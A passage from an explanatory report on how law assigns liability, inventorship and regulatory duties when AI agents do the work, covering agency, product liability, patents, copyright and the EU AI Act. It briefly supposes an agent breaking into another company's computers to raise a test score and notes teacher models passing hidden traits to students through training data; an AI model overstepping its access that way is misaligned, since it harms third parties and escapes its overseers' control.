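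Control is a harder problem for this theory because a principal must have the right to control its agent, and employers can't inspect Workday's scoring methods. Chang replies that employers keep that right even if they rarely use it, since they can switch features off, overrule a result or cancel the contract. But a customer can also cancel a spreadsheet subscription, so this kind of control doesn't distinguish an agent from a toolmaker. The argument rests almost entirely on employers having delegated the decision, and a court that applied the control requirement more strictly might reject it.

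Nobody has yet proved that Workday's tools discriminate. More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim. On 10 November 2026 the company asked the court to break up that group and to refuse a wider class action, and a hearing on the class action is due on 9 March 2027. Workday describes itself as a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge" and argues that each customer turns on and configures the features (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). The court has limited Workday's possible liability to what its own AI does and excluded screening on criteria an employer chose (Strydom, *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, 2026). California has adopted a similar principle by regulation. Since October 2025, its employment rules have defined an employer's agent to include anyone who performs the employer's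 functions through an automated system.

The line between a supplier's AI and an employer's settings will be harder to draw once AI agents choose the settings. If a recruiter asks an agent to "find people who'll stay" and it excludes anyone with more than 20 years' experience, neither the employer nor the supplier picked that criterion. The theory also doesn't reach far up the development chain. Chang thinks that a company that only publishes a model's parameters isn't the legal agent of employers who use the model, because they have delegated nothing to the company. The same reasoning would probably protect a developer whose model had helped Workday write its software.

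### Whose knowledge counts

Some claims require proof of what somebody knew. *Quoine v. B2C2*, from Singapore, is the leading case on applying this requirement to automated trading. Quoine ran an exchange for cryptocurrencies, including bitcoin and ether, and B2C2 traded on it with software designed by its director, Boonen. If the software lost its price data, it would offer ether at a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether. In April 2017 an oversight by Quoine stopped its own program from placing new orders, and the fallback price took effect. Thirteen trades went through at about 250 times the market rate of 0.04 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled them the next day, and B2C2 sued.

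Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 had taken advantage of it. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side knew that the other was mistaken about a fundamental term. A court can also set a contract aside if one side should have known about the mistake and behaved improperly. But no person on either side knew about the trades when the two computers made them.

The Singapore International Commercial Court (2019) decided to look at what the programmer of B2C2's trading software had known. The judge compared the software to a kitchen blender, since both do only what someone has set them up to do. The person whose knowledge matters is the cook who switches the blender on, but for trading software it is whoever made it work as it does. The judge called B2C2's program deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, and left open how the law should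 treat AI that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

A majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) agreed and made the test more precise. A court should ask whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken person would ever accept the offer, and whether he was trying to exploit that. It should also consider anything that he or the person running the program learned before the contract was made. Boonen had chosen the fallback price to protect B2C2 in extraordinary market conditions, so the contracts stood, and Quoine was liable for cancelling the trades.

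The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, disagreed. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and the state of the market. The answer was clear, because B2C2 itself had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote, and people who use them shouldn't have to accept whatever results from an obvious malfunction.

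A program written by a model can be as deterministic as Boonen's. But the majority traced what the program did back to what its programmer knew, and model-written code may have no human programmer. Suppose a trader asks an agent for software that keeps quoting prices if its data feed fails. The agent sets a fallback price of 10 bitcoin, and nobody reads that line. The trader knew there would be a fallback price but not what it was, and the model's developer had never heard of the trader. A court looking for actual knowledge would find none, so the trader could keep the windfall, which he would have been more likely to lose if he had read the code.

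Asking what the trader should have known would reduce that incentive to stay ignorant. In Singapore, showing that he should have known wouldn't be enough, because the court must also find that he behaved improperly, and failing to read a line of code may not count. An article on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2019) had already objected that it was unrealistic to credit a programmer with knowledge of a future mistake. The Court of Appeal replied that the programmer need only have foreseen the type of mistake. That answer helps if a person at least designed the fallback. SCL's *Explainable machine learning* doubts that the programmer's knowledge is the right test for decisions made by machine learning.

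Mance's test would produce the same result whether a person or an AI wrote the program. It is best suited to errors that anyone would recognise at once, as B2C2 did. It would be less useful in a fraud case, where the claimant must prove that a particular person meant to deceive. The prompts people gave an agent would probably be better evidence of that intent than the code it produced.

### AI as a product

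Product liability mostly doesn't depend on what anyone knew. In the United States, someone injured by a badly designed product can usually recover from the manufacturer by showing that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. According to FindLaw, the claim must involve harm to a person or to property other than the product itself. A business whose accounting software simply stops working has to rely on its contract.

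Courts have been reluctant to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide what was safe to eat. A US appeals court rejected their claim against the publisher, holding that the ideas in a book aren't a product. A chatbot's advice about medicines resembles the advice in that book, but it also results from how a company designed its software.

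In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024, following months of conversations with its chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. She also let Garcia pursue Google as the alleged supplier of a component, the language model behind the app. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

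The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product and its developer as a manufacturer. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* notes that the directive protects natural persons, so companies can't use it to claim for their own losses, and that it applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026. A model released earlier could still come under the directive if the company that released it substantially modifies it after that date.

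Under the directive, people can recover for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses like Moffatt's or discrimination claims like Mobley's. A claimant must show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that this caused the harm, but need not show that anyone was careless.

The directive requires courts judging a product's safety to consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after release. Under the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. If Matthias's adaptive lift injured someone, its manufacturer could therefore owe compensation even without being at fault.

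The directive also makes it easier to prove a case about complicated technology. If a claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity still makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or its connection to the harm, the claimant need only show that the missing point is likely. The court must then presume it, and the manufacturer has to disprove it. The preamble gives the example of a causal link that the claimant could prove only by explaining how an AI system works internally. This should help when agents have built much of a model, because a victim may not need to reconstruct which agent did what.

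The European rules are also hard to apply to information, which their preamble says is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that recommended covering sore joints with grated horseradish for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held, under the previous directive, that the newspaper wasn't a defective product. A chatbot's developer could cite that ruling, but would have a weaker case than the newspaper did, because the chatbot's software generates the advice instead of printing someone else's, and the new directive covers software.

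### What nobody could have discovered

Under the state-of-the-art defence, a manufacturer also escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge wasn't advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, either when it released the product or while the product was still under its control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, so a company can't rely on its own ignorance or its competitors' failure to check.

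Software often stays under its manufacturer's control for years because the company keeps updating it. If researchers later find a way to detect a fault, the company can't simply argue that the fault was undetectable at release. *EU Product Liability Directive 101* explains that another defence, for defects that appear only after release, isn't available when the defect comes from software, an update or a missing update within the manufacturer's control.

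Hidden traits in training data will test the defence that a defect was undiscoverable. Researchers have known since 2025 that teacher models can pass such traits on, but a company may have no practical way to find a particular trait in a particular model. It is unclear whether a defect counts as undiscoverable when such defects are known to occur. Germany's Federal Court of Justice faced a similar question in 1995, after a mineral water bottle exploded. It refused to let the bottler use the defence because the danger of damaged bottles was well known, even if nobody could have found the flaw in that one.

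A claimant could argue that a model with a hidden trait is like the bottle. The company could reply that the bottle was one faulty copy of a sound design, whereas every copy of its model has the trait, so the fault is in the design. The defence has traditionally applied more readily to design faults. The directive also lets member states refuse the defence for some or all products, so the outcome may depend on where the victim lives.

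### Laws against blaming the machine

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm can't argue that the AI caused it autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) acknowledges that no defendant was known to have succeeded with this defence. It cites *Moffatt* as an example of an attempt, but repeats a news report that wrongly attributes the tribunal's phrase about a separate legal entity to the airline.

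Under the statute, victims still have to prove every part of their case. Technology and business groups feared that the bill would prevent companies from presenting relevant evidence about their AI, and the final version addresses this. As FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* shows, defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or argue that someone else was at fault.

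A company can't defend itself by saying that its agent acted autonomously, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. This argument often fails because courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and don't require the company to have predicted exactly how it would happen. A company that releases a health chatbot can foresee bad medical advice, whatever the cause. The argument is stronger for an unusual harm, such as an agent breaking into another company's computers while trying to raise a test score, but it gets weaker each time such an incident becomes public.

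*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a Connecticut law in force since October bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, animals and natural features such as rivers.

In a 2017 resolution on robotics, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to study whether the most sophisticated autonomous robots should eventually become "electronic persons", themselves responsible for compensating for the damage they cause. Companies have a similar legal status, since they can own property and be sued without being human. More than 150 experts in AI, law and other fields objected in an open letter, and the Commission never proposed such a law. In 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems have no legal personality.

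An AI agent with legal personhood can pay damages only if someone funds or insures it. Suppose a developer sets up an agent as a legal person with €50,000, and the agent causes €2 million of harm. If victims could sue only the agent, they would recover 2.5% of their losses, and the developer would keep its profits. Compulsory insurance could fix this, but a legislature can require developers to carry it without making agents legal persons. Denying agents personhood prevents developers from avoiding liability this way, but it doesn't determine which person or company should pay.

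### Judging what the AI did

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), American law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that rules based on intention would leave too many harms without a legal remedy if courts applied them unchanged to AI. They would have courts use objective standards instead, which don't require software to have a mind. A court could ask whether the AI's behaviour met the standard of reasonable care, or treat the AI as if it intended the foreseeable results of what it did. If the AI fell short, the people and companies that design and deploy it would be responsible.

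They use "agents" loosely, to compare the software to someone who works for a principal. A company shouldn't owe the public less care because it has replaced a person with a program. Holding the company to the same standard of care would close the gap in vicarious liability. If an agent deletes medical warnings that a careful employee would have kept, the victim could point to the deletion itself without having to find a careless person behind it. In the trading example, the court could treat the software as intending to profit from other people's errors if that was the foreseeable effect of its fallback price.

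The proposal requires a standard for what counts as reasonable, and a human standard doesn't always fit. Suppose agents cleaning medical data make half as many errors as people, but some of their errors are ones no person would make. A court that compares each error with what a careful person would have done could find the company liable for those errors, even though patients are safer overall. If the court instead compares agents with other agents, a fault they all share could count as reasonable.

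In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue instead that the law should place duties directly on AI agents, and that agents in high-stakes settings such as government should refuse to break the law even when their principals tell them to. Ayres and Balkin's approach gives a company a financial reason to build careful agents, but it may not stop a principal who wants the law broken and expects to get away with it. A direct duty on the agent might, if developers can build agents that reliably comply. A person or company would still have to pay any compensation.

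*Machines Without Principals*, by David Vladeck (2014), predicts that fully autonomous machines "will not be tools" and asks whether it is fair to treat them as agents of someone else, or whether the law will need another basis for liability. But whether it is fair to make a company pay doesn't depend only on how much it controlled. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer can be liable for behaviour it neither chose nor foresaw, because it put the product on the market and can spread the cost across its customers.

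### The faulty filter in court

The man who took ibuprofen with warfarin was physically injured, so the limits on claims for purely financial loss don't apply to him. The table shows how he might bring a claim.

| Route | What he would have to show | Who would pay | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Someone at the company failed to take reasonable care, and this caused his injury | The company | Finding the careless step without access to its records |
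| Negligent misrepresentation | The company carelessly gave him a misleading answer, and he reasonably relied on it | The company | The terms of use may tell people to consult a doctor |
| US product liability | A reasonable alternative design would have been safer | The company | The court may treat the answer as information |
| EU product liability | The model was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and this caused his injury | The company, and possibly the supplier of a defective component | The same dispute about information, and the model's release date |

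The AI agents are instruments, but the manager and the designer of the approval process are employees, so under agency law the company is vicariously liable if they were careless. Reading 20 deleted answers would have revealed the fault, so a negligence claim looks strong once the man learns about the filter. The junior engineer faces less legal risk than her signature suggests, because victims usually sue the employer, which can pay.

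In California, the company couldn't defend itself by saying that an agent wrote the filter on its own. It could argue that the deletion made no difference, because a model trained on all the warnings might have given the same bad answer. To test this, an expert could train a second version with the deleted answers restored, then put the man's question to both versions many times. Suppose the restored version warns about bleeding 95% of the time and the released version 30% of the time. The released version fails to warn in 70% of attempts, and restoring the data would prevent at least 65 percentage points of those failures. The chance that it would have prevented this one is therefore at least

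(0.95 − 0.30) / 0.70 ≈ 93%.

That is well above the "more likely than not" standard that courts apply in civil cases. If the restored version warned only 60% of the time, the minimum would be 43%, and the experiment alone wouldn't show whether the standard was met. Claimants could hardly afford to retrain the model, so the European presumption for complex cases could help them a great deal.

The company could also argue that the man was partly at fault, since doctors normally tell patients on warfarin to avoid ibuprofen. If a California jury put his losses at $100,000 and his share of the fault at 20%, he would receive $80,000.

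The teacher model's developer probably isn't liable. The model's answers contained the warnings, and the company's filter removed them. *Garcia* suggests that the supplier of a language model can face a claim as a component maker, but the teacher model isn't part of the finished product. Only its answers were used in training, so a court would first have to decide whether training data can be a component.

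That question matters in the other version of the case, where the filter worked and the dangerous habit came from a hidden trait in the teacher. If the company took every reasonable precaution, a negligence claim would probably fail. A US product claim would depend on whether using another teacher, or making another design change, would have been a reasonable alternative. In Europe, the man wouldn't have to show that anyone was careless. The company would have to prove that no one could have discovered the defect, and he could cite the German bottle case to argue that the danger was already known. He could receive compensation even if, as Königs would say, nobody was to blame.

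## Who counts as inventor or author when AI does the work

A company sued over an injury may want to say that its AI acted alone, but it has the opposite interest when it applies for a patent. In the United States and Britain only a person can be an inventor, and US copyright covers only what a person created. The person who used the AI may qualify if it was a tool, but perhaps nobody does if it was more than that. The US patent office has settled this in applicants' favour by declaring that AI is always a tool, which leaves open what the person using it must have contributed.

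### Having the whole idea

Under US patent law, the inventor is the person who conceived the invention. Conception means forming in the mind "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The idea must be definite enough that a person of ordinary skill in the field could build the invention without extensive research. A general goal or a research plan isn't enough. Someone who wants a battery that lasts twice as long hasn't conceived it until they settle on the particular materials that achieve this.

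Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to establish that a machine could be an inventor. In July 2019 he filed US patent applications for two inventions, a "Neural Flame" and a "Fractal Container", and named his AI system DABUS as the sole inventor of both. He said he had contributed nothing to their conception. Because the statute requires a sworn statement from the inventor, he submitted one on DABUS's behalf, along with a document transferring DABUS's rights to himself.

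Thaler lost on narrow grounds. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit pointed out that the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", which ordinarily means a human being, and refers to that individual as "himself or herself", never "itself". The judges didn't need to consider what DABUS had done or what inventing consists of. They also left open whether people can patent what they invent with AI's help.

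Thaler lost in Britain too, where he also argued that owning DABUS made him the owner of whatever it devised, much as the owner of a cow owns its calf. The UK Supreme Court's *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023) rejects the comparison because an invention isn't tangible property. Owning AI agents therefore gives a company no right to patent what they devise by themselves. The company needs a human inventor, usually an employee, whose rights it can take over.

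Neither court examined Thaler's account of the facts. The UK Supreme Court remarked that the outcome might well have differed if he had claimed to be the inventor and to have used DABUS as a "highly sophisticated tool". At the hearing, Lord Kitchin repeatedly asked why he hadn't. Thaler's lawyer answered that doing so would have been dishonest, according to Managing IP's *UK Supreme Court wrestles with inventorship at DABUS showdown*. The machine and its output would have been the same either way, so the British result depended heavily on how Thaler described his part. Gowling WLG's *Patent applications must identify human inventors* notes that the judgment doesn't explore what it means for a machine to generate something "autonomously", which is what a company with a group of research agents would most want to know.

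### From junior partner to laboratory equipment

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) first gave its examiners guidance on inventions made with AI in February 2024. The guidance borrowed the Pannu factors, a test courts use to decide which of several people are joint inventors. Each person must contribute significantly to the invention, the contribution must not be trivial relative to the whole, and it must go beyond explaining what the field already knows. In effect, examiners treated the AI as an unnamed collaborator and asked whether the human had contributed enough.

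USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (November 2025) replaced this approach. It treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment, software and research databases, even though they may "provide services and generate ideas". Since a tool can't be a joint inventor, the Pannu factors now apply only between people. If one person worked with an AI, inventorship depends only on whether that person conceived the invention.

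Read literally, the USPTO's 2025 guidance is stricter than its 2024 guidance. Suppose an engineer supplies two of the five essential features of a new chip and an AI supplies the other three. Under the 2024 guidance, her two features might have been a significant contribution. Under the 2025 guidance, she must have conceived all five, since there is no co-inventor to account for the other three. She qualifies only if adopting the AI's suggestions counts as part of her own conception. The USPTO cites old cases in which inventors could use other people's ideas and advice without those people becoming co-inventors, but the inventors still had to arrive at the finished solution themselves.

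In practice the change probably helps applicants. Rich and Borella (2025), two patent lawyers, argue that the case law hasn't changed but the new director wants examiners to apply it more generously. Examiners also presume that the people named on an application are the true inventors. The presumption can fail later, when the patent's owner sues a competitor and the competitor argues that the patent names the wrong inventor. The judge would follow the courts' definition of conception, and the USPTO's guidance wouldn't bind her.

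Under the USPTO's rules for foreign applications, an AI's contribution can disappear from the record. South Africa has granted patents that name the AI system DABUS as inventor. An inventor applying in the US can usually rely on the date of an earlier foreign application, but not if that application names only an AI. If it names both a person and an AI, the US version must list only the person.

### Copyright and the human author

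Thaler brought a similar case over a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, made by another of his systems, the Creativity Machine. Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied, But One Thing Is Cert-ain* recounts that he described the picture as "Created autonomously by machine" and listed the machine as its author and himself only as the owner. The US Copyright Office refused to register it. In March 2025, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a human being must be the author of a work "in the first instance". A company can own the copyright in what its employees write, and the law treats the company as the author, but a person must have written the work.

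On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal. Such a refusal sets no precedent, so Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter* goes too far in concluding that this one essentially applies the rule nationwide. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026) notes that the justices could still take up the question in another case.

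As in the patent cases, Thaler's description of his own role kept the judges from a more useful question, in this case whether prompting an AI system can make someone the author of its output. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Denies Review in AI Authorship Case* reports that he gave the system prompts and didn't edit the result. He might have argued that the prompts made him the author, but he gave up that argument when he named the machine as the author.

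In a January 2025 report, the Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone don't currently give a person enough control over the output to count as its author, because the same prompt can produce many different results and the system determines most of the details. Repeatedly rewriting a prompt doesn't change this. A person can still have copyright in her own writing or drawing where it remains recognisable in the output, in her edits, and in a creative selection or arrangement of material the AI produced.

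Copyright covers the code a compiler produces, even though nobody typed it, because it is a mechanical translation of source that somebody wrote. When an engineer only asks Claude to fix a crash, there is no human-written program to translate. Claude writes most of the code that Anthropic merges, so a good deal of that code may have no US copyright. Engineers' choices about how to combine the pieces could protect the codebase as a whole, but that wouldn't stop a rival from copying a single file that Claude wrote from a brief request. The software that credits lines to Claude would help the rival show which files those are.

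By contrast, when a computer generates a work with no human author, Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act of 1988 treats whoever made the necessary arrangements as the author. Under that rule, a company could own code written by its AI agents without showing that anyone there had made a creative choice.

### A training method nobody planned

Suppose a research lead asks a group of AI agents to reduce the computing needed to train a small model to a fixed error rate on unfamiliar text. She writes the starting code and the program that scores each attempt, then moves on to other work. After 3,000 experiments, the agents have a method that needs 15% less computing. Every few thousand training steps, the method compares the model with an older copy and gives extra weight to passages on which the two disagree. An engineer reads the winning code, understands it and drafts a patent application.

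The lead didn't conceive this method. She had a goal and a way to recognise success, but a general goal doesn't meet the definition of conception. The agents arrived at a settled solution, but they can't be inventors. The engineer can describe the method in detail, which is how inventors usually prove conception, but the method was complete before she read it. If a colleague had written the code, nobody would call the engineer the inventor for understanding it. Calling the agents laboratory equipment doesn't explain why understanding their work should count for more.

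The USPTO might well grant the patent, since she would be the named inventor and examiners rarely check whether the named inventor is the real one. If the company later sued a competitor, the competitor could ask for the agents' logs, which would show that the method worked before any person had seen it.

The engineer's position improves if she adds something. Suppose she works out that the two copies disagree mostly about passages the model is starting to forget, and designs a version for images that measures forgetting directly. She conceived that version, and the company can try to patent it. (US courts also reject patents on abstract ideas, which is a separate obstacle for anything that consists mainly of calculation.)

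Copyright adds little protection. It covers the lead's starting code and scoring program, because she wrote them, but probably not the agents' code. Even if it did cover the agents' code, a competitor could read a description of the method and write its own code, because copyright never protects a method.

| Protection | Does it need a human creator? | What the company could hold | How a competitor could get round it |
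|---|---|---|---|
| Patent | Yes | The engineer's version for images, and doubtfully the original method | Use the logs to challenge the named inventor |
| Copyright | Yes | The starting code, the scoring program and people's edits | Write new code for the same method |
| Trade secret | No | The method, code, logs and trained parameters | Find the method independently |
| Contract | No | Promises from staff, suppliers and customers | Get the material from someone who promised nothing |

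So the company can still protect nearly everything by keeping it secret. Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because others don't have it, if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. This protection doesn't depend on who or what discovered the information. Secrecy also works well for training methods because they are hard to work out from a finished model.

Secrecy gives no protection against a competitor who makes the same discovery, and competitors now have similar agents. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs of the same 1979 conjecture in complexity theory within hours of each other, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports. Both companies were working on well-known problems, so this case may exaggerate how often their systems make the same discovery. But every developer wants cheaper training. If one competitor has a 5% chance each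 month of finding the method, the secret has a 40% chance of lasting 18 months (0.95<sup>18</sup>). With three such competitors working independently, the chance is 6%.

A patent holder has to publish the invention in return for up to 20 years of exclusive rights. If a company can't patent what its agents find, it has one less reason to disclose it. Thaler made this argument, and the Federal Circuit called it speculative. The effect on AI developers is probably modest, since they keep many training methods secret even when people devised them. But any extra secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find out how a model was built, as METR found when Anthropic redacted its evidence.

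### Training on a rival's output

A competitor can benefit from a secret method without discovering it, by training its own model on the outputs of the model built with that method. Copyright is a poor defence against this kind of distillation, because a developer has no copyright in its chatbot's answers if no person wrote them.

Developers therefore rely on contracts. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service have barred customers from using outputs to develop competing models. Microsoft could train Phi-4 on GPT-4o's output because it has its own arrangement with OpenAI, and other developers sell licences. But terms of service bind only those who accept them, so they don't bind someone who collects Claude's answers from public web pages.

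In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a committee of the US Congress that month. If these accusations are right, the terms of service didn't prevent the copying, and it is difficult to sue a company that uses thousands of false accounts from another country. Anthropic responded mainly with better detection of suspicious accounts and changes that make outputs less useful for training.

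Outsiders have little evidence for judging such accusations. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) tested whether AI models can tell which model wrote a text. They often attributed texts by new open-weight models to Anthropic or OpenAI, which is consistent with the reported distillation, according to the paper. This is weak evidence by itself, because two of the models doing the guessing tended to name those companies by default, and a model can also pick up Claude's style from the many Claude-written pages on the internet.

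The ban on using a model's output to train competitors fits awkwardly with the idea that the model is only its user's tool. A camera maker has no claim to its customers' photographs, and would seem absurd if it forbade using them to design another camera. Developers would reply that a model's answers pass on much of the capability they paid to create, whereas a photograph reveals little about how to build a camera. That is a good reason for the ban, but it implies that the output is partly the developer's work, which contradicts a customer's claim to be its sole author.

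### Whose name goes on the proof

Mathematicians have argued about the same questions, without patents or money directly at stake. According to *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), most academic publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which says that AI tools can't be authors because they can't take responsibility for a paper. Pennock (2026) reaches the same conclusion about agents that do research independently in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*. On this view, scientists who use such agents must oversee them, disclose what the agents contributed and answer questions about the results.

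AI companies have credited work done with AI in several ways. In February 2026 four physicists listed an OpenAI employee, Kevin Weil, as an author "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2, as Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett recount in *What does generative AI mean for science?* The paper on the unit distance problem, which an OpenAI model solved in May, lists "OpenAI" as its only author. An OpenAI researcher objected when a blogger singled out the people who had prompted the model and checked the proof, because he thought the whole company deserved the credit. Anthropic instead lists Claude as an author, a contrast Quanta Magazine drew in a November article on what authorship means in the age of AI.

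Crediting the company leaves open how much any person did, while crediting Claude shows that a model did some of the mathematics. Neither credit shows how much the model did. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) credits both the model and the Anthropic mathematician who worked with it, and devotes a section to how much the mathematician mattered. Alpöge has said that he guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end.

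When OpenAI released ten results in mathematics and computer science in August, it explained its position on authorship in a statement that *Quick clarification on authorship* quotes at length. OpenAI said that claiming human authorship of a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent how the proof came about. Its staff had helped prepare the manuscripts, and "we take responsibility for their correctness". The company thus accepted responsibility for the results without claiming that people had produced them.

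Critics of OpenAI's statement want credit and responsibility kept together. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June 2026, holds that specific authors take credit for a result and responsibility for its correctness. One of the declaration's authors called OpenAI's statement clever and "extremely political". The Association for Computing Machinery, a major publisher in computer science, requires every author to be an identifiable human and doesn't allow collective authorship, so its journals would reject a paper signed by OpenAI or by Claude. A reader of *Quick clarification on authorship* suggested adding an AI as co-author as a compromise, arguing that this would leave nobody less responsible because every human author already answers for the whole paper.

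Taking responsibility for a proof's correctness is fairly easy when a computer has checked every step. Crediting earlier mathematicians is harder, because a proof checker can't detect whether an argument came from someone else's paper. The Leiden Declaration criticizes models for often failing to cite the work they draw on. Within days of OpenAI's release, Howlett reported in *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that some mathematicians objected to how the company had gone about it.

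A company risks little by being candid about a model's part in a mathematical result, since nobody can patent a theorem, but it could lose a great deal by being equally candid about a training method. If Anthropic ever tried to patent a method from its project on supervising stronger models, a competitor could quote in court the company's own account of how little of the work people had done.

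## How regulators treat AI's part in building AI

AI laws put their duties on companies and other legal persons, however much of the building AI did. This is because regulators would find it much harder to accept that nobody was responsible for a dangerous model than a patent office would to decide that an invention has no inventor. Some of these rules also include a measure of AI's contribution, because using one model to help make another can change the company's duties.

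### Having a model developed

The EU's AI Act (2024) defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, text or decisions. Autonomy means some independence from human involvement. The Act treats it as a matter of degree, as Epoch AI's scale does, but the definition doesn't require a particular level. A chatbot that explains an error message and a group of agents that runs a training project are both AI systems, and neither can have legal duties.

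The Act places most of its duties on the provider. A company is a provider if it develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The phrase "has one developed" covers a company that pays contractors to build its model, and it fits a company that has AI agents build it equally well. The Act therefore rules out the same excuse as California's AB 316 and the EU's product liability directive, but it applies before anyone suffers harm.

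Of the four conditions, the Act covers checking the result most fully. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Providers must also document their training methods and the reasons for their main design choices. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring that a person understand the method. But an agent could write that document too, and a company could file it even if no one there could defend the reasoning.

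### Counting the teacher's work

The amount of computation used in training largely determines which models face the stricter duties under the EU's AI Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, meaning one that could spread widely through society, if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. According to the Act's preamble, this total includes calculations used to generate synthetic data, and European Commission guidelines from July 2025 explain how developers should count them.

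For a model that uses all its parameters on every token, the usual estimates are

training ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

generating ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens.

Producing a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Training on a token takes about three times as many operations, because the program must also work out how to adjust each parameter.

Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. This takes about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, just under the threshold for stricter duties. If a teacher model with 400 billion parameters wrote 2 trillion of those tokens, generating them adds 1.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations. The teacher model's work brings the total to 10.6 × 10<sup>24</sup>, so the company has to meet the stricter duties.

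The total is still not a good measure of AI's contribution. Suppose the company's agents also discover a training method that needs 15% less computing, as in the invented patent case. The training run falls to 7.65 × 10<sup>24</sup> and the total to 9.25 × 10<sup>24</sup>, so the model drops back under the threshold even though AI did more of the work. Regulators chose computing because it is a rough indicator of how capable a model will be. The total counts a teacher's writing because the writing takes many calculations, whereas a single good idea from an agent takes hardly any.

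The preamble also lists models that train other models among the possible sources of systemic risk. But it gives no way to measure that risk, so in practice the total amount of computing decides most cases.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Many companies start from a model that someone else built. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Its duties, such as documenting training data, then cover only the modification.

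If the company can't find out or estimate how much computing the original took, it uses a third of a fixed threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations if the original poses a systemic risk and 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> if it doesn't.

The table applies the test to two cases described earlier and a hypothetical one. It uses the formulas above and the token counts Google and Meta have published for their models, and it counts synthetic data towards the modification, as for an original model.

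| Modification | Computing used | A third of the original | New provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent tunes Gemma-3-4B for ten hours on one chip, as in PostTrainBench | At most about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 3.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> | No |
| DeepSeek trains a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on 800,000 samples | About 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> for each pass over the samples | 2.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No |
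| A company trains the same Llama model on 4 trillion tokens written by a teacher with 200 billion parameters | 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> for training and 1.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> for writing | 2.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Yes |

The third company becomes a provider only because generating the 4 trillion training tokens with the teacher model counts toward the threshold. If people had written those tokens, the company would have stayed below it.

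DeepSeek's samples changed how the Llama model reasons, but DeepSeek would have had to train the model on them about a thousand times to reach the threshold. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would currently meet the test. The test is easy to apply and spares small companies that only adapt a model, but it can miss a modification that uses little compute and has a large effect. For example, a teacher model can pass a hidden trait to its student through a few thousand lists of numbers, and training on those lists would fall far below the threshold.

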